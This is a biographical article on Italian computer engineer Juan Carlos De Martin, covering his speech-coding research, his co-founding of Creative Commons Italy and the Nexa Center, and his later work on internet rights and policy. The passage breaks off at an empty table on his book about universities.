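# Juan Carlos De Martin: engineer at Politecnico di Torino and co-founder of the Nexa Center

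## Training and work in speech coding, 1991 to 2005

Juan Carlos De Martin is an Italian computer engineer, a full professor at Politecnico di Torino (the technical university of Turin) and a public commentator on digital technology. In 2006 he and the jurist Marco Ricolfi founded the Nexa Center, the university's interdisciplinary research centre on internet and society. According to the Nexa Center for Internet & Society's *Juan Carlos De Martin* page, he now mainly studies how digital technology and democracy affect each other, and especially who holds power as a result. His book against the smartphone came out in 2023. Earlier in his career, he spent more than a decade working on compressing voices and pictures for transmission over phone networks and the internet. In his curriculum vitae, De Martin (2025) dates his interest in digital technology and society to the later years of that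 work, around the time he and Ricolfi launched Creative Commons Italy in 2003. When an interviewer for the website Creatori di Futuro suggested that new technologies keep arriving with a reassuring story that makes them seem indispensable, he agreed and said he had watched a sequence of them over 35 to 40 years.

De Martin graduated in electronic engineering, on the computing track, from Politecnico di Torino in 1991. His first job was at SSB, a Turin company, where he managed the design of a set-top box for a national newspaper. The box received the paper's contents in encrypted form over teletext, a system that carries pages of text inside a television signal. A hardware specialist worked with him, and De Martin wrote all the software and worked on it through the final tests. He then began a doctorate at Politecnico, spending 1993 to 1995 at the Signal Compression Laboratory that Allen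 Gersho directed at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He received the doctorate, in electronic engineering and telecommunications, in 1996.

### How a speech coder works

De Martin's subject at Santa Barbara was speech coding, which compresses a digitised voice into fewer bits per second so that it can travel over a phone or internet link. Standard digital telephony measures the sound signal 8,000 times a second, enough to capture frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, and stores each measurement in 8 bits, for a total of 64,000 bits a second (64 kbit/s). Coders usually cut the signal into short frames. At the standard rate, a 20-millisecond frame holds 160 measurements, or 1,280 bits. The coders De Martin worked on in the 1990s used between 32 and 70 bits for the same 20 milliseconds.

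Nobody can send the waveform itself on that budget. A low-rate coder sends a recipe for making a similar sound. The encoder first exploits the fact that the mouth and throat change shape slowly, so that each sample is roughly a weighted sum of the samples just before it:

x̂ₙ = a₁xₙ₋₁ + a₂xₙ₋₂ + … + aₚxₙ₋ₚ

For every frame, the encoder finds the weights a₁ to aₚ that minimize the prediction error. These weights define a filter that represents the vocal tract. Subtracting the prediction from the real sample leaves a residual, eₙ = xₙ − x̂ₙ, which represents the source of the sound. In a vowel, the source is regular pulses from the vocal cords; in an "s", it is close to noise. The encoder sends the filter, usually as a set of numbers called line spectral frequencies, and a short description of the residual. To keep both short, the sender and receiver store identical codebooks, which are lists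 of typical values, and the encoder transmits only the number of the best-fitting entry. The receiver rebuilds the source signal and runs it through the filter.

Most of the difficulty lies in the residual, and De Martin and Gersho (1996) proposed a new combination of methods for coding it in *Mixed-Domain Coding of Speech at 3 KB/S*. In a vowel, the residual repeats almost the same shape at every vibration of the vocal cords. Their encoder extracts and sends one such cycle per frame, and the decoder fills in the missing cycles by gradually turning one transmitted cycle into the next. They coded the cycle as a waveform to avoid modelling the phases of its frequency components, but used those components to fill in the missing cycles because smooth change is easier to produce there. For each new cycle, the encoder starts with a shifted copy of the previous one and corrects it with a single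 pulse, then with a codebook entry.

A voiced frame uses 24 bits for the filter, 7 for the pitch, 1 to mark it as voiced and 31 for the cycle, for a total of 63 bits every 20 milliseconds, or 3.15 kbit/s. Sending the shift would take another 7 bits, but the decoder can calculate it from the pitch, though this takes more computation and makes the sound slightly worse, mostly at transitions. When De Martin and Gersho left out the rounding step, the rebuilt speech was almost indistinguishable from the original, so nearly all the remaining damage came from how coarsely they described the cycles. In side-by-side listening, the coder sounded as good as or better than a 4.15 kbit/s coder for Inmarsat satellite phones and a 4.8 kbit/s US government standard. These comparisons were informal and gave no count of listeners, so they support little more than the claim that the coder sounded about as good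 with fewer bits.

### Texas Instruments, 1996 to 1998

Texas Instruments was among the companies that helped fund the Santa Barbara work, and in 1996 De Martin joined its central research laboratories in Dallas. He worked there on voice for cellular, satellite and internet telephony and took part in standards work at the European institute ETSI and the International Telecommunication Union.

His colleague Alan McCree had earlier developed, with T. P. Barnwell, a coder model called mixed excitation linear prediction, or MELP. Older coders of this family drove the vocal-tract filter with either pulses or noise, but MELP can mix the two, which suits real voices better. The US government had just adopted a 2.4 kbit/s version as its Federal Standard. In *A 1.7 KB/S MELP Coder with Improved Analysis and Quantization*, McCree and De Martin (1998) aimed for a lower rate, to free bits for the redundancy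 that protects speech from errors on a poor radio channel.

The two budgets per frame look like this:

| What the encoder sends | Federal Standard, 2.4 kbit/s | McCree and De Martin, 1.7 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal-tract filter | 25 bits | 21 bits |
| Fourier magnitudes (fine detail of the pulse) | 8 | 0 |
| Gain (loudness) | 8 | 5 |
| Pitch and overall voicing | 7 | 6 |
| Voicing by frequency band | 4 | 2 |
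| Flag for irregular pulses | 1 | 0 |
| Synchronisation | 1 | 0 |
| Total per frame | 54 | 34 |
| Frame length | 22.5 ms | 20 ms |

Thirty-four bits every 20 milliseconds is 1,700 bits a second, about one thirty-eighth of the telephone rate.

Some of the savings come from leaving data out, such as the Fourier magnitudes. The filter takes fewer bits because neighbouring frames of speech resemble each other, so the encoder can predict the filter from the previous frame and code only the difference. It has two predictors, each with its own codebook, tries both on every frame and uses one bit to tell the decoder which did better. The filter also became more accurate. On speech outside the training material, average distortion (weighted to match hearing) fell from 1.06 to 0.97 decibels, and the share of frames more than 2 decibels off fell from 2.4% to 0.81%. The flag for irregular pulses is also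 gone. When a voice turns creaky, the encoder instead makes the transmitted pitch value jump from frame to frame, which causes the decoder to produce irregular pulses.

McCree and De Martin also changed how the encoder finds the pitch. The encoder splits the frame into subframes and tries several common values for the repetition period. For each common value, it finds the best period for each subframe within a narrow range around that value, then keeps the common value with the strongest overall match. This helped most in transitions and creaky speech, where a single period fits the whole frame badly.

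The formal listening test used a slightly earlier version of the coder, with 32 bits per frame, which McCree and De Martin (1997) had described in *A 1.6 KB/S MELP Coder for Wireless Communications*. Five listeners heard 102 pairs of sentences from ten speakers and had to choose between the new coder and the Federal Standard. They preferred the new coder in five of six conditions. For clean, unfiltered speech they preferred the Federal Standard, probably because the new coder lacked the Fourier magnitudes.

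Five listeners is a small panel, and background noise also complicates the result. Of the 102 sentences, 64 had traffic, office chatter or other noise behind them, and McCree and De Martin had added a noise suppressor in front of the new coder. For those sentences, the listeners were judging the suppressor along with the coding. The result does show that the two together sounded better at two thirds of the bit rate, which is what a phone maker would want to know, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from using the bits more efficiently.

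With error protection, the 1.7 kbit/s coder needed 3 kbit/s in total. The protection sent five bits for every three bits of most of the data and left the least audible part of the filter description unprotected. In informal trials, when the channel flipped 5% of bits, about 3 errors in 10,000 remained after correction, and the speech was virtually flawless. The speech was still quite good at 7%, but near 9% the correction began to fail and speech quality fell. When a frame could not be corrected, the decoder estimated its contents from the preceding frames.

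Both themes recur in his patents. Patent Leaderboard's *Juan-Carlos DeMartin* page lists two US patents with Texas Instruments, both granted after he had left. The 2002 patent, with McCree and Krishnasamy Anandakumar, covers a system that adapts the data and its error protection in wireless communications. The 2004 patent, with De Martin as sole inventor, covers ways to conceal lost frames of speech.

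### Voice and video on an unreliable internet

De Martin returned to Italy in 1998 as a researcher at the National Research Council (CNR), a public research body, and later became a senior researcher there. He founded and led the first multimedia communications group at the CNR's institute for electronics and telecommunications in Turin. Also in 1998, he and Angelo Raffaele Meo, a pioneer of Italian computing, founded the Internet Media Group at Politecnico, which works on streaming, videoconferencing and voice over the internet. According to the group's site, Meo also chaired a ministerial commission on open source software in Italian public administration. In the summer of 1999, De Martin taught a graduate course on speech coding at the University of Texas at Dallas.

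The internet posed a new problem because it drops whole packets when it is busy, whereas a radio link damages bits. Engineers had proposed a network with two classes of service, "premium" for packets that must arrive on time and "best effort" for the rest. Sending an entire video as premium works, but it is expensive and premium capacity is limited. In *Distortion-Based Packet Marking for MPEG Video Transmission over DiffServ Networks*, De Martin and Quaglia (2001) proposed using premium service only for packets whose loss a viewer would notice.

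Their method estimates how much the picture would suffer if a given packet were lost. Each packet holds one slice of a video frame. If it goes missing, the decoder substitutes the slice from the same position in the previous frame. The encoder can make the same substitution in advance and calculate the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the true pixels and the substitutes. The error is low for a still background, where the old slice nearly matches the new one, and high for a moving object. The encoder marks the slices with the highest error in each frame as premium, up to a fixed share, and always includes the packets with header information, because the decoder cannot work without them.

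De Martin and Quaglia tested this on a standard 40-frame clip, repeated 50 times to average out random losses, and dropped up to 20% of the best-effort packets. Picture quality was clearly better than in the unprotected stream with as little as 11% of packets marked premium. Choosing packets by the damage their loss would cause gained up to 2.3 decibels over marking the same share at random, which corresponds to roughly 40% less squared error. Random marking gained only about half a decibel over no marking, much as expected, since protecting a random 11% of packets prevents about 11% of the damage.

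The test used a single clip and spread losses evenly, which favoured the method because real congestion tends to cause losses in bursts. It also coded every frame independently, which may have understated the method's value. Ordinary video encodes most frames as changes from others, so a lost slice can damage several frames in a row, and ranking packets well might then matter more. De Martin and Quaglia acknowledged that the error measure would have to include effects on later frames to capture this.

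De Martin (2001) applied the same idea to telephone calls in *Source-driven packet marking for speech transmission over differentiated-services networks*. Using a standard 8 kbit/s speech coder, he got clearly better sound than in the unprotected call while sending as little as one fifth of the stream as premium. Both schemes rely on a network that sells better delivery. They choose among packets within one person's stream, so they do not favour one company's service over another's, but they are closely related to the dispute over network neutrality, the principle that internet providers carry all traffic without favouring or slowing particular services. His group later published on network neutrality.

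### The 2005 award and the post at Politecnico

By his own account, De Martin shared a best paper award at ICME 2005, an international conference on multimedia, for a paper on recognising speakers by their voices. In *Low-Complexity Automatic Speaker Recognition in the Compressed GSM AMR Domain*, Petracca, Servetti and De Martin (2005) asked whether a phone could identify a speaker from compressed speech data alone, without using memory and battery power to turn it back into sound.

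A coder for mobile phones already extracts the pitch, the loudness and the shape of the vocal tract, so its output should preserve some of the speaker's identity. The three researchers took nine values from each frame and measured how widely each varied over time relative to its average and how lopsided its distribution was. They compared how much these two measures differed between speakers with how much they differed within one speaker. The lopsidedness of the pitch values separated speakers best. The relative variation of one of the vocal tract values was almost useless for telling them apart.

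Seven men and seven women each supplied 90 seconds of speech as a reference and 150 seconds for testing. The system assigned each test sample to the speaker with the nearest statistics. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

| Length of speech sample | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 71.7% |
| 10 seconds | 87.7% |
| 15 seconds | 96.0% |
| 20 seconds | 100% |

The perfect score comes from 98 samples from only fourteen people. Petracca and colleagues also chose the relative weight of the two statistics by experiment and mention no third set of recordings for this, so the reported figures may be slightly too high. Accuracy fell as they added speakers, especially with short samples, so it could fall further with a larger group.

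Petracca, Servetti and De Martin (2009) later tested a related task, verifying a speaker's identity by voice, with 100 speakers. With 10 seconds of speech, the system had an equal error rate of 5.93%, the point at which it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected people at the same rate. With 30 seconds, the rate was 3.80%. The idea still worked with far more than fourteen people, though the two sets of figures measure different things. The 2009 paper also names the monitoring of calls on professional networks as a use for such systems. The method, first developed to save a phone's battery, could also help an operator work out who was speaking on a line.

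De Martin was still at CNR when he presented the 2005 work. Later that year he took a permanent post as an associate professor in the department of control and computer engineering at Politecnico di Torino. He has since become a full professor there, though his curriculum vitae lists both ranks under one entry, "2005 to present", and gives no date for the promotion.

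## Creative Commons Italy, the Nexa Center and Harvard, 2003 to 2016

De Martin was still a researcher at CNR when he first met Marco Ricolfi, on 14 July 2003. Ricolfi taught intellectual property law at the University of Turin and had been in touch since 1999 with Lawrence Lessig, the American law professor who chaired Creative Commons. De Martin had also been following Creative Commons, after an earlier interest in free software and software patents. De Martin and Ricolfi write in *The First 15 Years of the Nexa Center for Internet and Society* (2023) that they decided at that meeting to propose an Italian branch to Lessig.

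Lessig and others had launched the Creative Commons project seven months earlier. Copyright normally reserves most uses of a work to its owner, so anyone who wants to copy a photograph or a song has to ask permission. With a Creative Commons licence, the author gives everyone permission for some uses in advance. Lessig accepted the proposal, and that November Creative Commons (2003) announced the Italian project. Turin's law department would translate the licences, and the CNR institute where De Martin worked would handle the technical side, with De Martin as the technical contact.

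### Adapting a licence to Italian law

All six Creative Commons licences require users to credit the author. The author chooses whether to allow commercial use, and whether to allow adaptations freely, allow them only if the adapter releases the result on the same terms, or forbid them.

Lawyers had written the first Creative Commons licences for US law. Glorioso and Mazziotti (2008), in *Alcune riflessioni sulle licenze Creative Commons e i diritti connessi*, recorded that the founders soon saw this as a serious limit on worldwide use. The remedy was "porting", which meant translating a licence and adapting it to another country's copyright law. Under Creative Commons' procedure, a local project lead wrote a draft, opened it to public discussion and wrote a second draft, which Creative Commons reviewed before the launch. For the first Italian version, Ricolfi directed a group of five lawyers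 and one engineer, De Martin.

Some differences were easy to handle. For example, authors in Italy cannot give up the right to be named. The original licences let authors do so, but hardly anybody wanted that option, so the US organisation dropped it from version 2.0, the first version that the Italians adapted.

*Free Software and Creative Commons Licenses in Italy* (2015), a report for a congress of comparative lawyers, explains why public licences are hard to classify in Italian law. The Civil Code defines a contract as an agreement, but a person who downloads a free photograph pays nothing and signs nothing. The licence might instead be a one-sided promise by the author, but the code makes such promises binding only in listed cases, and the nearest case, a promise to the public, can lapse after a year. One possible solution is to treat the licence as an offer that binds only the person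 making it. Such an offer becomes a contract unless the other side rejects it, and anyone who downloads and uses the work has arguably lost the chance to reject it.

A second obstacle is that Italian law requires written proof of a transfer of rights over a work. The closest exception is an old provision for moulds, engraved copper plates and "other similar means to reproduce a work". A digital file arguably counts as one of those means, but no court had ruled on this by 2015. Better drafting of the licence could not have removed either doubt, because both come from the general law.

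European law gives whoever invested substantially in assembling a database a special right over its contents, separate from copyright. The Italian version 3.0 licences waive this right so that it does not block the reuse of scientific data. Musuruane (2022), in *CC-BY-3.0 IT license*, pointed out to fellow contributors to OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map, that publishers who choose the Italian "attribution" licence cannot require credit if only the database right protects their data. A town that published its street data under this licence could therefore have given up the right to credit without meaning to. This is one contributor's reading, but the clauses he quotes are fairly direct.

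De Martin handled the technical part, where his knowledge of streaming was useful. Each licence has a machine-readable form that lets software detect the terms attached to a file. By 2007 the Internet Media Group, which he co-directed, had developed a streaming server that could read these data and tell listeners what they were free to do with a programme. Creative Commons' *CC Italy* (2007) called it the first server able to do this. It did not enforce the terms.

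The Italian licences came out on 16 December 2004, at a conference in Turin attended by over 100 people. De Martin's *CC Italy Launch Report* notes that Ricolfi called there for changes to the role of collecting societies, which license works and gather fees on authors' behalf. De Martin was the project's public lead from 2005 to 2012, a role that included talks with SIAE, the main Italian collecting society, and with publishers and national newspapers. The daily *La Stampa* put the archives of its supplements on books, science and money under Creative Commons licences. Other interested institutions included the Chamber of Deputies, the national statistics institute and Turin's Egyptian Museum.

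Besides its legal purpose, porting served to give volunteers in each country a clear task. *CC Global Summit 2011* (2011) recounts Lessig saying that it showed Creative Commons was "not an American thing". Porting also left the organisation with over 550 licences, according to Creative Commons' *Porting Project*. With version 4.0, Creative Commons replaced porting with a single text designed to work worldwide, with official translations. De Martin and Ricolfi's centre coordinated the Italian translation, which came out in July 2017. The translators stayed close to the English but did not translate "fair use", a US doctrine with no exact Italian counterpart.

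In 2018 Creative Commons ended its agreements with all national affiliates while redesigning its network. The Nexa Center decided not to apply to join the new one, partly because its research had shifted to other topics.

### From a Harvard course to a centre in Turin

In 2004 De Martin's CNR institute and several partners invited Harvard's Berkman Center to hold its Internet Law Program in Turin. The Berkman Center had grown out of a small centre that Charles Nesson and Jonathan Zittrain founded at Harvard Law School in 1994, and its scholars argued that the internet had to be studied from several disciplines at once. The course, the program's first in Western Europe, ran from 25 to 27 May 2005 and required no legal background. The Berkman Center's *ILAW Turin Starts Today* reported that Zittrain lectured on the first morning about the internet's history and possible futures. The audience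 then discussed how to keep the internet open despite growing worries about security. Yochai Benkler later spoke about the networked information economy. The Italian lecturers included Ricolfi, Meo and the jurist Stefano Rodotà.

De Martin and Ricolfi trace the Nexa Center to those three days. Their Creative Commons group was informal and had a single task, and meeting the Harvard lecturers convinced them that it needed a permanent organisation with a wider subject. They prepared for about a year, partly at Harvard, where they studied how the Berkman Center worked. On 30 November 2006 they announced the new centre at a meeting of De Martin's department council.

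Although it is called a centre, Nexa is administratively a research group within the department of control and computer engineering. The law department, where Ricolfi worked, was a close partner from the start but signed a formal agreement only in April 2023. A board of trustees reviews the centre's work every year. The first trustees included Nesson, Benkler, Rodotà and Meo.

De Martin, an engineer, and Ricolfi, a jurist, could together study questions that neither could answer alone. In 2011, for example, they and four co-authors surveyed private copyright registries for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Such registries use technical tools to record who registered a work and when, and the records may later serve as evidence in court. But De Martin and Ricolfi (2023) write that research proved difficult, especially on the engineering side. They blame Italy's system of research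 evaluation, which since 2011 has made it risky for young engineers to work at the edge of their discipline. This is the founders' own account, though they had little reason to exaggerate a weakness of their centre.

Money has been a constant constraint for Nexa. The Piedmont Region paid for the start-up phase and Politecnico supplied offices, but Nexa hires its own staff. Since the start-up phase, its money has come mainly from European Commission projects, with some donations. It accepts company money only under strict rules, to protect its independence from large technology firms, and has carried out three projects with the telecommunications operator TIM. The founders admit that European funding only rarely lets them study what their community finds most important, and that success rates are falling.

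Nexa holds an evening meeting on the second Wednesday of most months and a lunch seminar on the fourth, where a guest presents a book, a project or an idea. By mid-2023 it had held more than 160 evening meetings and 100 lunch seminars. It has also run a yearly conference for the general public since 2009 and a mailing list with some 800 to 900 members. In November 2008 the centre issued its first public statement, which called for the repeal of the "Pisanu" decree, a measure that severely restricted public Wi-Fi in Italy.

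De Martin and Ricolfi still direct Nexa, and Maurizio Borghi joined them as a third co-director in September 2022. Borghi is a professor of commercial law at the University of Turin who previously directed a centre for intellectual property policy at Bournemouth University. The Nexa Center now also works on AI. It helped draft Italy's white paper on AI in 2018 with the government's digital agency, AGID. In 2025 it took part in a study with the EU Intellectual Property Office on what generative AI means for copyright, the subject the group started with in 2003.

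Nexa's founders have become less hopeful. The center's first motto was "Studying the Internet, exploring its potential and experimenting new ideas". In 2023 they called it "somewhat optimistic" and suggested a new one about the consequences of digital technology for humanity and the planet. They wrote that a few US companies had come to dominate the digital world, and that finding powers able to oppose them had become a priority.

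### COMMUNIA and the public domain

Creative Commons licences work within copyright, so they depend on owners who are willing to share. They don't help with a book whose owner refuses or cannot be found. Nexa's first European project, COMMUNIA, focused on the public domain, the works and information that anyone may use because copyright does not restrict them, or no longer does. De Martin coordinated the project from 2007 to 2011.

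COMMUNIA grew from 36 partners to 50, from Europe, the United States and Brazil. Its budget was slightly above one million euros, or roughly 20,000 euros per member over three and a half years, which could not have paid for much original research. Its main activity was a series of twelve international meetings on the value of the public domain and on copyright policy. De Martin organised them and supervised the resulting policy recommendations to the European Commission and the member states.

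In a paper for a 2008 COMMUNIA conference, Ricolfi reviewed the copyright problems of digital libraries, including preserving digital material, collecting web pages, and dealing with out-of-print books and "orphan works", whose owners nobody can identify or find. He asked whether copyright was still the right tool or whether another mechanism, which he called Copyright 2.0, should replace it. By 2011 he was arguing that it was "high time" to replace the copyright of the last three centuries, and that the EU should take the initiative.

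His chapter on the same theme appeared in *The Digital Public Domain: Foundations for an Open Culture* (2012), which De Martin edited with Melanie Dulong de Rosnay. They presented the book at the European Parliament on 18 June 2012 and released it free online under a Creative Commons licence. Europe did not replace copyright, and Ricolfi's proposal was probably too large for such a network to achieve. COMMUNIA's smaller but more lasting products were its Public Domain Manifesto, which volunteers translated into several languages, and an association in Brussels that was still defending the public domain in 2023.

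### Public data and open access

Governments collect maps, statistics and registers for their own work, and companies and citizens can put them to other uses. But a file that anyone can download may not be legal to republish. Copyright or the database right may cover it, and the office that published it may have said nothing about either. Nexa worked on this problem in EVPSI (2009 to 2012), a regional project for Piedmont, and in LAPSI (2010 to 2012), a European network of 20 members on the legal aspects of public sector information. De Martin also coordinated a successor, LAPSI 2.0, in 2013 and 2014.

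Italian law of the period illustrates the kind of problem LAPSI dealt with. *Free Software and Creative Commons Licenses in Italy* explains that the digital administration code treated public data as open by default, so that people could reuse them without agreeing to a licence, but also defined open data as data available under a licence that permits reuse by anyone, including commercially. Guidelines from the national digital agency eased the contradiction by letting users assume a Creative Commons attribution licence, which required them only to credit the source, if an office had not specified the terms. Italy also had its own open data licence. The first version obliged users to share their results on the same terms, which critics found too restrictive, and the second required little more than attribution.

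De Martin and Ricolfi credit the two projects with helping Piedmont become the first Italian region to open a public data portal, in May 2010, and with contributing to the revision of the EU directive on public sector information. The regional project probably did more for the portal, since LAPSI began only in 2010. LAPSI's contribution to the directive is harder to judge, because many other groups try to influence a European law. Federico Morando, Nexa's former executive director, and some colleagues used what they had learned at Nexa to start a company in the field.

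De Martin applied the same principle at his own university. He presided over Politecnico's library system from 2007 to 2011 and, according to his curriculum vitae, ran it again from 2013 to 2015 as the rector's delegate. During his time there he devised and supervised the university's first open-access repository, an online archive where researchers deposit their papers for anyone to read without a subscription. From 2013 to 2015 he was also Italy's national point of reference on open access for the European Commission.

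### Neubot and the neutrality of the network

In his 2001 work on packet marking, De Martin assumed a network that sells better delivery for some packets. Ten years later, his centre was trying to find out whether internet providers were already favouring some traffic without telling their customers. It used Neubot, short for "network neutrality bot", a free program that gathers data on how an internet connection performs. Simone Basso did most of the work on Neubot, during his doctorate at Nexa and afterwards.

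A single slow reading is weak evidence that a provider favours some traffic, since the cause may be a weak wireless signal at home, a busy hour or a distant server. Evidence of unequal treatment requires a comparison in which only the type of traffic changes, such as two transfers between the same computer and the same server, close together in time, that imitate different services. If one of them is repeatedly slower, and this happens to many customers of one provider but not to those of its competitors, deliberate slowing becomes a likely explanation. This is still an inference, and the measurements do not show why the provider acted. A provider that recognised the test traffic could also let it through at full speed.

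De Martin and Ricolfi are rightly careful about this, and write that Neubot "had the ambition" to detect possible violations. Measurement Lab, a distributed platform for measuring the internet, took in the program in January 2012, which mattered partly because Neubot needed many comparable readings. In 2011, a paper on network neutrality that De Martin co-wrote with members of his research group won a best paper award at IEEE ISCC, a conference on computers and communications. It was the group's second such award, after the one for a paper on recognising speakers.

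### Harvard, Keio and the global network

The Berkman Center appointed De Martin a Faculty Fellow in May 2011, and he spoke there that month about the future of the university. He held the title until 2015, through three renewals, and then became a Faculty Associate. The center had renewed that appointment seven times by August 2023, and in 2026 the Berkman Klein Center's *Governance of Technology & the Internet* page still lists him in that role. He has held both titles alongside his professorship in Turin. He spent one semester in residence at Harvard in 2011-2012 and made shorter visits in 2013, 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2019.

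Students travelled between Turin and Harvard in both directions. A Harvard student came to Nexa in 2010 to study the negotiations over ACTA, an international anti-counterfeiting treaty. In 2012 De Martin started an elective course at Politecnico called "Digital Revolution", which taught engineering undergraduates the history, law, sociology and philosophy of their subject. For several years Harvard's Berkman Center took one of the course's best students as a summer intern. The course ran until 2020, when the university was about to end all its elective courses.

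From 2011 to 2014 De Martin was also a Senior Visiting Researcher at the Internet and Society Laboratory of Keio University in Japan. In December 2012 Nexa took part in a Harvard symposium on linking such centres worldwide. This led to the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, whose eight founders included Nexa, Harvard, the MIT Media Lab and the Oxford Internet Institute. Nexa, which had begun as a copy of Harvard's centre, coordinated the network from October 2014 to October 2016. De Martin chaired the network's steering committee, and about 80 centres were members at the time.

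## Newspaper columns, public advice and the technology festival, 2010 to 2024

De Martin became a newspaper columnist in 2010, four years after he co-founded the Nexa Center. According to his curriculum vitae, he wrote columns for the Turin daily *La Stampa* from 2010 to 2016, for *la Repubblica* from 2016 to 2019, and for *La Stampa* again in 2020 and 2021. In the same years, ministries and Parliament began asking for his advice, and he wrote a book on what universities are for.

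### The columns: from access to power

In 2010 De Martin wrote that Italian politicians were mishandling the freedom the internet offered. In *La legge che zittirà i blogger* (2010) ("The law that will silence bloggers"), he said that for about fifteen years technology had let people exercise free speech almost fully and at little cost, an aspiration at least as old as classical Greece. The law in the title was probably a wiretapping bill, then before Parliament, that would have forced websites to publish corrections within 48 hours of a request. In August he wrote a column on network neutrality. Sissa (2010) replied on Nexa's mailing list, in *articolo su La Stampa di oggi*, that neutrality would get the political weight it deserved only if more people understood the network.

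At the end of that year the government repealed most of the "Pisanu" rules on public Wi-Fi, as Nexa had demanded in 2008. From 1 January 2011, cafés, hotels and libraries no longer had to copy users' identity documents or keep records of their online activity. In *Le tre zavorre che frenano l'internet tricolore*, De Martin credited the government with removing a rule that no other developed country had. He compared Italy to a runner with weak legs who had lost one of several iron balls from his ankles, and he called for a multi-year national digital agenda.

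In October 2012 De Martin, Oddenino and Rodotà (2012) published an appeal in *La Stampa* in favour of the existing model of global internet governance, in which all interested parties take part directly. They thought it could be improved but considered it one of the main reasons for the internet's success. That December the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, tried to agree a new telecommunications treaty at a conference in Dubai. Eighty-nine countries signed and 55 refused, including the United States, Japan, India and all of Europe. In *Il rischio guerra fredda su Internet*, De Martin (2012) called the conference a substantial failure and admitted that it was hard to say why it had failed.

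His fullest statement from these years is the La Stampa article *Sarà la forza delle democrazie a plasmare il futuro di Internet* (2016), published the day he lectured on the same subject at a Turin school of politics. He divides the relation between the internet and power into three parts. The power *of* the internet comes from its role as the infrastructure for news, trade, friendships and political movements, which lets it shape what billions of people think. Power *in* the internet is the share held by each player, such as a cable owner, phone designer, software developer or platform like Facebook. Companies fight over these shares in court, and parliaments change them through rules on seemingly technical matters such as network neutrality.

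Power *over* the internet means the authority to make strategic choices about it. In a democracy, De Martin writes, that authority can belong only to the people. But peoples exercise sovereignty nation by nation, while the internet is global and there is no global people to vote on it. He doubts that treaties like those used for trade would be enough, because the internet affects individual rights so deeply that it needs democratic control. This is a stricter test than the one in the 2012 appeal. A model that includes companies and engineers alongside governments may work well without giving citizens the final say.

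De Martin proposes human rights as a solution, which could set limits that apply whoever is in charge. This is only a partial solution, since somebody still has to enforce those rights against companies based elsewhere. He seems to accept this, because he ends by saying that the strength or weakness of existing democracies will decide the network's future.

At *la Repubblica* he continued to write about power. In May 2016 he argued, much as some American researchers did at the time, that a company as powerful as Facebook needs outside checks whatever its intentions. The Nexa Center for Internet & Society also lists a July 2018 column titled "I veri padroni digitali" ("The real digital masters") and one from March 2020, back at *La Stampa*, on how the coronavirus crisis had shown how central the network was. Throughout the decade he held that the internet was a matter for democratic politics,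 but his concerns changed. In 2010 he worried about clumsy Italian laws and slow connections, and by 2016 he also worried about the concentration of private power.

### The Declaration of Internet Rights

De Martin had already helped to write a list of human rights when he proposed such rights as a remedy in 2016. In *Verso una Costituzione per Internet*, he credits the idea of the list to Stefano Rodotà, who asked in 1973 whether people needed a "Bill of Rights" to protect them from the growing computer files that states and employers kept on them. Like Rodotà, De Martin also values what computers can do. He writes that the technology that lets someone work from a terrace by the sea also lets an employer expect answers on a Sunday. It opens jobs to disabled people and people in remote areas, but it also lets a firm search worldwide for an engineer who will accept three euros an hour.

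De Martin concludes that such questions are political and that legal or technical expertise alone cannot settle them. He therefore presents a bill of rights as one of several pillars. He was encouraged that the British, French and Italian parliaments had all begun work on digital rights or digital democracy within a few months of one another, though they knew little or nothing of each other's plans. He signed the essay as an associate professor, so he became a full professor later.

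The Italian effort was a study commission of deputies and outside experts, set up by the president of the Chamber of Deputies and led by Rodotà. De Martin's curriculum vitae lists him as a member from 2014 to 2018, while the Nexa Center for Internet & Society puts his appointment in 2013. The commission first met in July 2014, so the later date is more likely. De Martin was in the small group that wrote the first draft. The commission opened this draft to public comment online for about five months and released the final Declaration of Internet Rights on 28 July 2015.

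The Declaration has fourteen articles. Article 2 makes internet access a fundamental right, and article 4 gives every person a right to network neutrality. Article 8 bars courts, offices and companies from basing a decision that significantly affects someone solely on automated profiling.

The Declaration is not legally binding, and the motion that the Chamber later approved in its favour did not change that. Three days after the release, De Martin (2015), one of the drafters, wrote in *Internet, la Carta c'è. Ora bisogna applicarla* ("The Charter exists. Now it must be applied") that Italy had returned to the centre of the international debate on the network after an eclipse of many years. That assessment is generous, and the headline is more sober, since it implies that the practical work had yet to begin.

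### Government working groups

From 2017 to 2018 De Martin sat on the AI task force of the Agency for Digital Italy (AGID). Its main product was the 2018 white paper, which the Nexa Center helped to draft and describes as the first Italian document with recommendations on how public administration should use AI.

Several other appointments followed:

| Period | Body | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | Working group of two ministers and an undersecretary | Online hate |
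| July to November 2021 | Working group of three ministries | National AI strategy |
| 2021 to 2022 | Working group of the labour ministry | Management of workers by algorithm, and the future of work |
| From October 2022 | Unit in the prime minister's office | Special powers over strategic companies |

The work on AI strategy ended the month the government adopted its strategic programme on AI for 2022 to 2024. The special powers, often called "golden power", let the government block a takeover or attach conditions to it in sectors such as defence, energy and communications. De Martin's unit supplies evaluation and strategic analysis for these decisions. This work is related to the question he raised in 2016 about who owns the cables and the software, though it concerns national security more than democracy. He also spoke before two Senate committees, on hate speech in July 2021 and on the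 "metaverse" a year later.

Successive governments appointed him, which is good evidence of his standing. His influence is much harder to estimate, because the bodies he served on worked collectively and ministers could ignore their advice.

From 2016 to 2019 he was also the founding director of a national laboratory on computing and society, which belongs to a consortium of Italian universities. In October 2016 he spent a month in Paris researching digital power.

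### *Università futura*

De Martin's book on universities developed over about six years. On 17 May 2011, according to the Berkman Klein Center, he gave a talk at Harvard with Charles Nesson called "The Post-Humboldtian University". Wilhelm von Humboldt's ideas guided the founding of the University of Berlin in 1810. His model combined academic freedom and self-government with having the same people teach and do research. The talk's title suggests that the network age had left this model behind. In its 2012 podcast with De Martin, "University 2.0", the centre introduced him as the latest thinker to foretell the end of the university as we know it.

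By 2017 he had moved closer to Humboldt. In *Università futura*, De Martin (2017) treats digital technology as a "faithful handmaid" and argues that people should first decide what kind of society they want, then what kind of university would serve it, and only then which technology to use. He dedicated the book to Nesson and to Angelo Raffaele Meo, presented it at the Italian Senate and at Harvard in February 2017, and released it under a Creative Commons licence.

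The book starts from five global challenges and adds a sixth for Italy:

| Challenge | The problem | What universities should do |
|---|---|---|
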